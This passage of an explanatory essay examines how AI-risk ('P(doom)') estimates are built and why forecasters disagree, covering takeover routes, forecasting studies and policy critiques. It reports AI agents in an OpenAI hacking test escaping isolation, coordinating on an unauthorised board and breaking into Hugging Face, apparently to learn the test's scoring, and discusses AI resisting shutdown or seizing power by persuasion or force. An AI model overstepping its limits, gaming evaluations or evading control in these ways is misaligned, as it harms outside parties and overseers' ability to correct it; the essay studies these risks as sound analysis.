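$$0.04 \times 0.50 + 0.08 \times 0.50 + 0.08 \times 0.15 = 7.2\%$$

The same sum gives 6.8% for mass death and about 1.3% for extinction.

The largest source of risk differs by outcome. Persuasion accounts for 4 of the 7.2 points for loss of control, instability for 3.2 of the 6.8 points for mass death, and direct attack for 0.8 of the 1.3 points for extinction. People who disagree about which route is the most dangerous could therefore agree on every number in the table but have different outcomes in mind.

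The forecaster could also honestly quote several values of P(doom). If she means extinction, it is 1.3%. If she counts either mass death or loss of control, it is between 10 and 13%, depending on how often the two happen together. Paul Christiano gave a merged figure like this in a November 2026 lecture. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him putting "maybe 20 percent" on misaligned AI disrupting normal life within a year, "because you are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage". A listener can't tell how much of the 20% is death, or whether the deaths would come from an attack or from fighting around it. *Varieties of doom* complains more generally that people who merge different outcomes under one word also merge the threat models behind them.

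### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumptions | Loss of control | Mass death | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 7.2% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| 4 points move from persuasion to direct attack | 7.2% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Instability doubles to 16% | 8.4% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| Extinction, given a direct attack, rises from 20% to 50% | 7.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% |

In the second row, direct attack has an 8% chance and persuasion 4%. The forecaster is no more worried than before that AI will gain power, but she thinks it more likely to use force to do so. Her figure for loss of control stays the same because she thinks both routes are equally likely to lead to it, while her figure for extinction rises by almost half. An assumption about violence can therefore greatly change an estimate of how many people will die without changing an estimate of who will be in charge.

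Doubling instability raises mass death by almost half but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to extinction.

The last row keeps the chance of an attack the same but makes attacks deadlier. Since half of attacks lead to loss of control, a 50% chance that an attack kills everyone would mean that roughly every successful attack does. The chance of extinction nearly doubles, and the other two totals stay the same.

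Adding one percentage point to the chance of a route raises the total by one point multiplied by the probability of extinction given that route. An extra point of direct attack therefore adds 0.2 points of extinction, while an extra point of instability adds only 0.01. Similarly, the effect of changing a conditional probability depends on the chance of the route. If the forecaster decides that a war fought with engineered pathogens could reach almost everyone, and raises extinction given instability from 1% to 11%, the total rises by 0.8 points, ten times as much as it did when she doubled the chance of instability. She probably thought least about the 1%, because it looked too small to matter.

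### When routes overlap

Some futures fit more than one of the three rows, because persuasion can help prepare an attack and war can make a takeover possible. A forecaster who estimates each route's probability separately will probably count such futures twice.

Suppose 2 of the 4 points she gives to direct attack are for attacks that an AI prepares by persuasion, and she also included them in the 8% for persuasion. Persuasion without an attack then has only a 6% chance, and it adds 3 points to loss of control instead of 4. Suppose also that half of the takeovers in her instability row are attacks by AI systems during a war, which she has already counted under direct attack. Removing them lowers the total by another 0.6 points. Her total for loss of control should then be 5.6%, so the published 7.2% would be nearly 30% too high.

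The error can become absurd when the probabilities are large. A pessimist who gives each route a 40% chance of ending in loss of control would get a total of 120%. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one ended that way would be

$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$$

If the routes were always the same events under different names, the total would be 40%. The pessimist's three answers are compatible with any total from 40% to 100%, so we can't tell which total the pessimist believes without asking how often the routes coincide.

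One remedy is a rule that assigns each future to a single route, as Critch and Tsimerman do when they put each extinction scenario in the first row that fits. The forecaster could count every future in which AI systems use force as a direct attack, and use the other rows only for the remaining futures. A different rule would change the routes' shares but not the total, provided she adjusted the conditional probabilities to match. So "how much of your P(doom) comes from war?" has no single right answer, even for someone whose beliefs are clear. A more exact method is to give every combination of routes its own row, but three routes already make seven combinations, and few people have separate opinions about all of them.

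A common cause can also link routes that don't overlap. For example, an all-out AI race might have a 50% chance of happening, and direct attack, persuasion and instability might have chances of 7%, 14% and 14% in a race but 1%, 2% and 2% without one. The averages are the original 4%, 8% and 8%. If the conditional probabilities stay the same, loss of control has a 12.6% chance in a race and 1.8% otherwise, which averages to the original 7.2%. A sum over separate routes therefore stays correct when there is a hidden common cause, although the product of a chain of steps would be badly distorted.

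Because the routes share a cause, changing one assumption at a time is a poor guide to how people's views will change. If the race begins, the forecaster should raise her estimates for all three routes together, which takes her extinction figure from 1.3% to 2.2%. The shared cause also makes the routes more likely to overlap, because an AI attack is then more likely to come when governments are already close to war.

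Leaving out a route makes the total too low, the opposite error from counting one twice. The three rows cover 20% of possible futures, and the sum treats the other 80% as safe. If there were a 1% chance of extinction in that 80%, from something the forecaster never thought of, her figure would rise from 1.3% to 2.1%. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a long commentary on the views of an OpenAI researcher, objects that judging AI risk scenario by scenario puts whatever nobody has imagined in the "things turn out OK" category. The objection is fair, though it doesn't establish how large the missing term should be. Adding a row for "other" would at least require the forecaster to choose a number.

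### A tree of threat pathways

In May 2026, a team from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published a website where people can do this kind of calculation with their own numbers. As Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues explain in *We made a map of the doom debate*, the user chooses a danger, such as the death of everyone, and a period, such as 30 years. A tree then splits possible worlds into those where AI makes the danger more likely and those where it doesn't, and adds up the danger from each. The first group splits again according to whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. If it comes from one, the user estimates how likely that AI is to have an internal model of the danger and, if it has one, how likely it is to expect the catastrophe it causes. For example, a simple missile-warning system that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation would have no such model.

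The branches at each split must add up to 100%, so this design avoids the problem that Nate Soares found in long chains. The site's reset button sets every value to 50%, and the total is then 50% however many branches there are. Setting all six steps in Carlsmith's chain to 50% would give 1.6%. Someone who hedges every answer therefore gets a much higher P(doom) from the tree than from the chain, and neither figure is much evidence about AI.

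The tool calculates how fast the total changes with each input, as the worked example does by adding a point to a row. It also compares two people's trees to find their cruxes, the disagreements that contribute most to the gap between them. In an example from Herrington and colleagues, one person thinks worlds with several dangerous AIs have a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the other thinks 15%. The first person's total would rise by 2.2 points if they accepted 15%, and the second person's would fall by 2.4 points if they accepted 10%. Dividing these changes by the five-point difference gives the chance each person assigns to such worlds, 44% and 48%, so they nearly agree on how likely such worlds are.

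Settling a disagreement can also widen the gap between two people's totals. One person may have the higher total because they are more pessimistic about every branch except one. If the other persuades them to be more pessimistic about that branch too, the gap grows. So people who compare only their totals may not notice that they agree on more of the facts.

The sensitivity tool can find the cruxes between two particular people, but Herrington and colleagues have not reported a survey of users' trees that would show which cruxes are common. The site includes ready-made trees for prominent people, but an AI model estimated these from public statements, and the people themselves have not endorsed them.

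While trying to separate the branches of the tree, the team noticed they had been assuming that a dangerous AI must want the catastrophe. They now think it much more likely than before that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause one by mistake. They compare their earlier assumption to a chimpanzee reasoning that humans could never be foolish enough to change their own planet's climate, because they can fly to the moon.

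The three routes of the worked example don't match the branches of this tree. According to the second post in the *We made a map of the doom debate* series, a conflict that nations start because they fear each other's AI belongs with the dangers from several AIs, while one AI that gives weapons to a rogue state belongs under a single dominant AI. An AI that rules by persuasion and one that rules by force could both fall under the single dominant AI too. The tree has no separate place to record a shift in probability from persuasion to force, so a user who made that change would have to remember to raise the chance of death within that branch.

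The first split, on whether AI increases the danger on balance, is also awkward, and the team admits it argued about how to define this. If AI prevented several pandemics and then caused a war, the war would seem to fall on the non-AI side. The post also describes the branches as both "independent" and mutually exclusive, but they can't be both, because being in one branch rules out the others. Adding the branches' probabilities only requires them to be mutually exclusive.

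Several readers thought the tree contained the wrong questions. One saw no use in asking whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe, and preferred separate questions about how quickly AI will improve, whether today's alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another cared most about whether countries would agree to a strong ban. The team replied that part of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. That seems true, but it limits what the automatic search for cruxes can find. If two people disagree mainly about a ban, their numbers will differ in several branches, but the tree won't show why.

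Users can enter ranges instead of single numbers. The team's recommended mode repeatedly samples each range independently and reports the spread of totals. When the ranges share a common cause, this usually makes the result look too certain. In the race example, the values for all three routes are high together or low together. If high and low values were drawn independently, all three would be high only one time in eight, and extreme totals would be too rare.

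A range also doesn't record how much evidence lies behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests replacing a single probability with three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, the evidence that it won't, and ignorance. A 25% probability could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The ratio of evidence for and against is the same in both, but someone with the second set of numbers knows almost nothing. The worked example gives persuasion and instability the same 8%, although there have been many wars to learn from and no case of an AI gaining power through persuasion.

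### A participant's criticism

One participant in the AI Safety Camp project came to think that much of the tree-building was premature. The participant's essay, *Are we locked into p(doom)*, sorts the claims in such trees into three kinds. Empirical claims, such as that nuclear weapons exist, are about the present and can be checked. Conditional claims are forecasts, such as that AI will exceed human abilities within a decade. Definitional claims look like facts but depend on what the words mean. One example is "sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals", where instrumental goals are those that help with almost any other aim, such as acquiring resources. The participant argues that nobody can meaningfully give a probability to definitional claims, and that the usual case for doom is full of them.

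The example is not very good, because researchers can test systems for instrumental goals once they define "sufficiently capable" and say how they would recognise such a goal. But this supports the advice to settle definitions first. Two people who put 30% and 90% on the claim may be imagining different systems, and a crux-finding tool would report their misunderstanding as a disagreement about AI.

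The participant also objected that an earlier version of the tree had a dozen or so nodes about what AI can do and only two about the world around it. The participant built an alternative tree in which doom requires AI to make dangerous conditions worse faster than people can correct them. This definition would suit the instability route better, because the same AI system could be harmless in a well-governed country and disastrous in one on the edge of civil war. But it is harder to turn into a probability of extinction, because conditions can worsen this way for years without everyone dying, and the definition sets no threshold for how bad they must become.

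Makers of similar tools have been modest about what the results mean. *Map of AI futures*, an earlier interactive flowchart, is meant to help people start conversations and reflect on their views. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this* describes the calculation as a way to express beliefs rather than evidence for them, and says that all the numbers are guesses.

### The questions put to Joshua Achiam

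Joshua Achiam was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, and OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) lists him as its chief futurist. He has put the probability that everyone is dead within ten years at one in a million, and within 100 years at "much less than 100%". In the comments on *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a reader asked what lay behind the very low figure, taking it to refer to misaligned AGI killing everyone by 2032. The reader offered four possible explanations:

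- AGI won't exist by then.
- Only AI much smarter than humans could take over, and that won't exist by then.
- Misalignment will cause problems, but not a takeover or extinction.
- A takeover is plausible, but it wouldn't kill every person.

These would be very different views of the future. Three imaginary people can all arrive at one in a million:

| Reason for the low figure | AGI by 2032 | Takeover by 2032, given AGI | Everyone dead by 2032, given takeover |
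|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is a long way off | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| AGI wouldn't take over | 50% | 0.02% | 1% |
| A takeover would leave survivors | 50% | 20% | 0.001% |

The person in the last row thinks there is a 10% chance of AI taking over the world by 2032, a thousand times what either of the others thinks. The people in the first two rows agree on the chance of extinction and the overall chance of takeover, but they would react very differently to news. If a company built AGI next year, the person who had thought it was a long way off should raise their probability of extinction about a thousandfold, to 0.1%, while the other should double theirs.

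The reader then asked Achiam for the probability of a violent takeover by misaligned AI if AGI exists by 2032, where "violent" meant that a significant number of people die or suffer harm. Assuming AGI by 2032 removes the disagreement about when it will arrive, and the definition of "violent" includes takeovers that don't kill everybody. The question also covers later takeovers by more powerful systems, so someone who expects the danger in 2035 would still have to include it. The answer would show whether Achiam doubts that AI would seize power at all. If he gave a high number, the next question would be how many people he expects a takeover to kill. No reply from him appears in the thread.

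His other statements suggest that the question would still miss much of what worries him. He has said that anyone who puts the chance of AGI "immediately and intentionally" killing everyone at 5 to 10% or more is not thinking clearly, but that judgement is about direct attack. He also wrote in 2023 that AI "won't have to take what it is given freely", because market incentives favour handing it decisions. He considers accidents and human malice plausible causes of extinction too. For example, people could ask a helpful, aligned AGI to solve a scientific problem, then use the answer to build a superweapon. None of these requires a violent takeover by misaligned AI.

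So Achiam and a critic with a high P(doom) would need to answer at least two more conditional questions. If AGI arrives, how likely are people to lose control for good without a fight, and how likely are they to kill most of humanity with something AGI helped them make? His one-in-a-million figure covers only the death of everyone, from any cause, within ten years. For the full century, he has committed only to "much less than 100%", which is consistent with both 2% and 50%.

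## Why do informed people give such different figures?

Joshua Achiam's critics can only guess why he puts his figure at one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with very different figures to question one another over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that each side learned to explain the other's case well, but neither changed its figures much.

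### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists, who in the 2022 tournament had all put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree. Robins's 0.12% is this sceptical group's final median, so his readers' objection was right.

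The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

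| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001 to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4 to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments accounted for little of this small convergence. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, as OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and regulators were starting to pay attention. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover.

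The groups also disagreed about disasters that leave many survivors. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. That 32-fold difference is smaller than the 250-fold difference for existential catastrophe, where the medians were 25% and 0.1%.

### What would change their minds?

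The participants and organisers then looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. A good crux could reasonably go either way and would greatly change people's estimates for 2100. The sceptics' low starting estimates limited how much they could expect to change them. If someone at 0.1% thought they had more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

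The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the outside world. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If a group did reach that conclusion, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%.

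Answering even this question would close only about 5% of the gap. In a typical pair, the concerned person's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if it did not, while the sceptic's would stay near 0.2% either way. A positive finding would therefore widen the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to narrow by about one percentage point, because both people think a negative finding is more likely.

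The answers to six questions would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group. These questions included whether the American economy will grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government will require tests of AI systems before release, and whether Democrats and Republicans will divide over AI. Public debates about AI are often about these subjects, but most participants saw little connection between them and extinction.

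A major war would raise the concerned group's forecasts much more than the sceptics'. The organisers asked about an official war, lasting at least a year, between two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia. If one began by 2030, the median concerned participant would put AI catastrophe at 40%, compared with 19% otherwise. The median sceptic's figure would rise from 0.12% to 0.20%. The concerned participants may think that war makes governments careless with AI, or that such a war would be a sign that AI had already destabilised the world. Readers can't tell from the forecasts how much each explanation matters, because participants mostly allowed for whatever else would be true if the event had happened.

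For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. Participants did not trust the other side's judgement enough to treat its changes of mind the same way.

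### The gap over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction caused by AI or by people using it, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned, median | Sceptical, median |
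|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The medians for the separate periods need not add up to the total. But they show that the concerned group expected nearly all the danger this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

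Much of the remaining difference in forecasts to 2100 comes from how people expect AI to cause harm. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by then, compared with 0.02% among the sceptics. The gap was much smaller for extinction through human misuse of AI, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics were more pessimistic about people using AI in a way that makes life much worse without killing everyone, giving it a 4% chance against 2%. Their low P(doom) therefore reflects doubts about a direct attack by AI more than confidence that AI will turn out well. One of them thought the group regarded a 1% risk as high.

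### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Some people who work on AI safety suspect that sceptics have never properly considered the case for doom. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found some support for this. A third of them had never heard of the alignment problem or knew little more than its name. For instrumental convergence, the share was 63%. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to develop the same instrumental goals, including self-preservation. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which does not match its own table.)

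In Field's survey, the experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Field describes two clusters of opinion, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent, and he thinks explaining the concepts better would help. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed answered, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the work.

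The two clusters are not completely opposed. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Hearing the arguments raises newcomers' estimates, at least immediately afterwards. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and the moderator, Greg Kestin, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two men wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved up a band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates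 and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The audience had chosen to come and hear about Soares's book, and the comparison includes only about half of them. Some may have felt that the speaker hoped for higher answers, even though the survey was anonymous. Without a comparison group at a sceptic's lecture, nobody can tell whether newcomers were responding to the strength of the case or would have moved towards any confident speaker. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject gave similar estimates to the rest, so the link Field found between familiarity and concern did not appear in this audience.

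Some AI researchers probably give low figures because they are unfamiliar with the arguments for higher ones. This doesn't explain the low figures from sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project well. After weeks of discussing instrumental convergence, they could list it among the other side's best arguments, but they hardly changed their estimates.

### Facts, forecasts or values?

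*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, more than in their values. The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. It identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared 9,182 opposing pairs from different speakers. Values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed whether AI companions are good for people.

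Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose figures lie at opposite ends of the published range, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its mistakes. LeCun expects gradual progress in which defences keep up with attacks. For example, he thinks a personal AI assistant will filter out manipulative messages much as software now filters spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

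Koçak and colleagues had to infer part of this reasoning. Across all the subjects they studied, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated, and speakers were most likely to leave their values unstated. Two people checked the models' work for a sample of 30 speakers. The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith over his last step suggests that values may also matter more when the outcome is disempowerment instead of death.

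### How soon, and how far beyond humans?

Both groups in the institute's project expected powerful AI this century, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Asked whether AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work by 2100, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%.

The sceptics argued that the remaining 5% could hold AI back for a long time. Self-driving cars handled most situations years before they could handle all of them, and a system that excels at mental work may still need people to build and repair things. New technology also takes longer to spread through the economy than its inventors expect. Some sceptics thought AI would run short of useful training text, or that superintelligence would need new scientific ideas.

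The concerned group replied that AI would speed up its own improvement once it matched human researchers. They said AI would not need robots at first, because it could act through computers or through people it paid or blackmailed. This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't be dangerous until it has robots, but it doesn't explain how AI would manage without human maintenance, the obstacle that Vermeer's team at RAND identified.

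### Would people notice a misaligned system and correct it?

Concerned participants thought a capable system would probably develop dangerous goals. During training, a system can learn to behave as people do without acquiring their motives, so it may act very differently in a new situation. Instrumental convergence would also give it a reason to resist being switched off. Limiting the goal might not help, because it is hard to write limits that remove this incentive, and someone may eventually build a system without them.

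The sceptics answered that a reason to seek power is not enough to make a system seek it regardless of the risks. Violence is dangerous for the system too, they argued, and deception takes effort and may be discovered. They added that goals requiring everyone's death are a small part of all possible goals, and that training on human writing should push systems towards human values. Some accepted that the theory showed dangerous goals were possible, but wanted to see them in real systems before calling them likely.

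Field's survey suggests that researchers differ more about whether people could stop an AI that seeks self-preservation and control than about whether one will arise. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35 for the claim that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. For the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Many academics seem to expect these drives but still believe, or at least have not ruled out, that people could turn the AI off. The safety researchers' averages are rough because the sample included only about ten of them.

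### Would society react in time?

Sceptics expected dangers to become obvious while there was still time to deal with them. They also thought people might decide not to use a technology they had already invented. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, whether because of its cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The median concerned participant gave 4%.

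The concerned group cited the competitive pressure on companies and governments to go ahead. One participant complained that the leading companies were already neglecting simple safety measures.

When asked about particular policies, concerned forecasters often expected their estimates to change little. Yet three of them lowered their figures because of the attention that politicians and the public gave to AI that spring. People evidently aren't very good at predicting what will change their minds, which is also a reason to be cautious about the project's conditional forecasts.

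### How much do failed predictions of doom matter?

Sceptics often point out that many past predictions of catastrophe were wrong. One participant mentioned the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Concerned participants accepted that such predictions usually fail, but thought AI was too different from earlier technologies for the comparison to be very informative.

A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives an idea of how much the record could show. It starts from complete ignorance about how often predictions of a certain kind come true. If n of them have failed and none has succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is

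$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After ten failures this is about 8%, and after a hundred about 1%. Reaching the sceptics' 0.1% would take roughly a thousand failed predictions as credible as the one about AI, and few people would claim there have been that many. For extinction, the count can also only include failures, because nobody would survive a correct prediction.

Sceptics can get a much lower number from humanity's long survival. If people have lived through 2,000 centuries, the same rule gives about a 0.05% chance of extinction in the next one. However, none of those centuries contained advanced AI. The concerned group looked instead at what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, and cited the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. That comparison is also imperfect, because many species survived. One concerned participant lowered their estimate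 after learning more about how often other species had died out since humans appeared.

The rule gives a different answer for each set of past cases and provides no way to choose among the sets. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that had survived for so long, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would go on living safely beside something much cleverer.

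### What do track records show?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions. In one large comparison cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2023 about the year 2100 looks about 130 times as far ahead. On some political questions, experts have beaten simple extrapolation over 25 years, but they were far less accurate than over one or two years.

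A follow-up published in September 2025 checked the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the benchmark results that occurred only a 9.7% probability.

In the tournament, experts predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, only three years after the forecasts, so the experts were off by five years and the superforecasters by ten.

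These errors are only weak direct evidence about extinction. Test scores tend to rise together, so several bad forecasts about them may amount to one mistake. The sceptics in the later project also expected very capable AI by 2100, but thought it would almost certainly not kill everyone. The median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if AI solved them.

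The errors weaken one sceptical argument, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. Superforecasters expected the gold medal to take 13 years, but it took three, so they overestimated the wait more than fourfold. If the sceptics' date of 2450 for AI to replace humans as the main force in the world were wrong by the same factor, the true date would be around 2120. There is no good reason to expect the same factor to apply to such a different question. But an error of that size would mean that today's children might have to face the problem, and a slightly larger one would bring it into this century.

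### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

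To someone who was already worried, this looks like instrumental convergence in practice. The agents had a limited task, but they attacked an outside company because doing so might help them with it. They cooperated in large numbers, which supports Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems might side with one another. In the 2023 project, some concerned participants had said that finding dangerous abilities through testing would reassure them, because it would mean the tests worked. This incident offers less of that reassurance because OpenAI noticed late. According to its technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

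A sceptic can point out that the agents were in a hacking test, so one would expect them to hack. Their apparent interest in the scoring suggests a badly controlled exercise more than a wish for power. People found out within days, OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and it later paused part of its training for two weeks. On this reading, the incident was the kind of early warning sceptics expected, and society responded to it.

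Both readings fit the facts, and the incident does not settle the METR question from 2023. That question requires models that can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation, and a break-in alone does not establish all three abilities. The incident comes closer to another of the project's questions, which was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The median concerned participant gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%. The organisers counted hacking without human direction as power-seeking, but people could argue about whether containing the agents counts as disabling the system.

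If it does count, the 2023 answers suggest how each side would react. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if such a shutdown happened and about 18% if it did not. The median sceptic put it at 0.20% and 0.12%. Both groups would give the evidence almost the same weight, since each rated catastrophe about 1.7 times as likely with a shutdown as without one, but their estimates would be 12 percentage points further apart than if it had never happened.

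## Can a P(doom) figure guide decisions?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while informed people give P(doom) figures that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should leave those figures out of their decisions. They say that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that nobody can give adequate reasons for any particular P(doom). They republished the essay in October 2026 because the figures were influencing politics more than ever.

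### Three ways to defend a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a model or personal judgement. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, and choosing a different comparison group might change their estimate by 20%. People have proposed comparing extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

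A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, but that assumption is much less secure than the asteroid calculations, and it doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

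The remaining basis for a P(doom) figure is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called Evan Hubinger's September 2026 figure of more than 10% "a hunch with a percent sign".

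### Can anyone check the forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record is enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a forecast of extinction, though people often trust forecasters on that basis. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because the two subjects have little in common.

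They also raise a mathematical objection about rare events. Suppose two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, judges would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

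Those numbers are so large partly because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to tell the two forecasters apart. A contest made up of rare events would distinguish them much better. For example, the cautious forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If her figures were right, the probability that none of the events would happen is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So judges can detect exaggeration by using enough rare events, but they still couldn't tell whether someone who is good at estimating the risk of plane crashes is also good at estimating the risk from AI.

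Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because of self-selection among people who work on AI. Scoring rules may also push the figures up. Under the rule Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure has a reason to pick a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside most reasons why the figures might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI.

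### What the critics accept

They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unprecedented events, and they don't object to research on extinction forecasts or to companies using them. In 2026 they added that they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. Both think forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, can help governments because people can check those forecasts.

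They still want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

A reader of the essay asked how they could know that. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it. The reader also thought a good policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible. This criticism seems fair, because although the burden of proof may settle what a government is entitled to do, it doesn't show that the risk is small.

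### Decisions without a stated number

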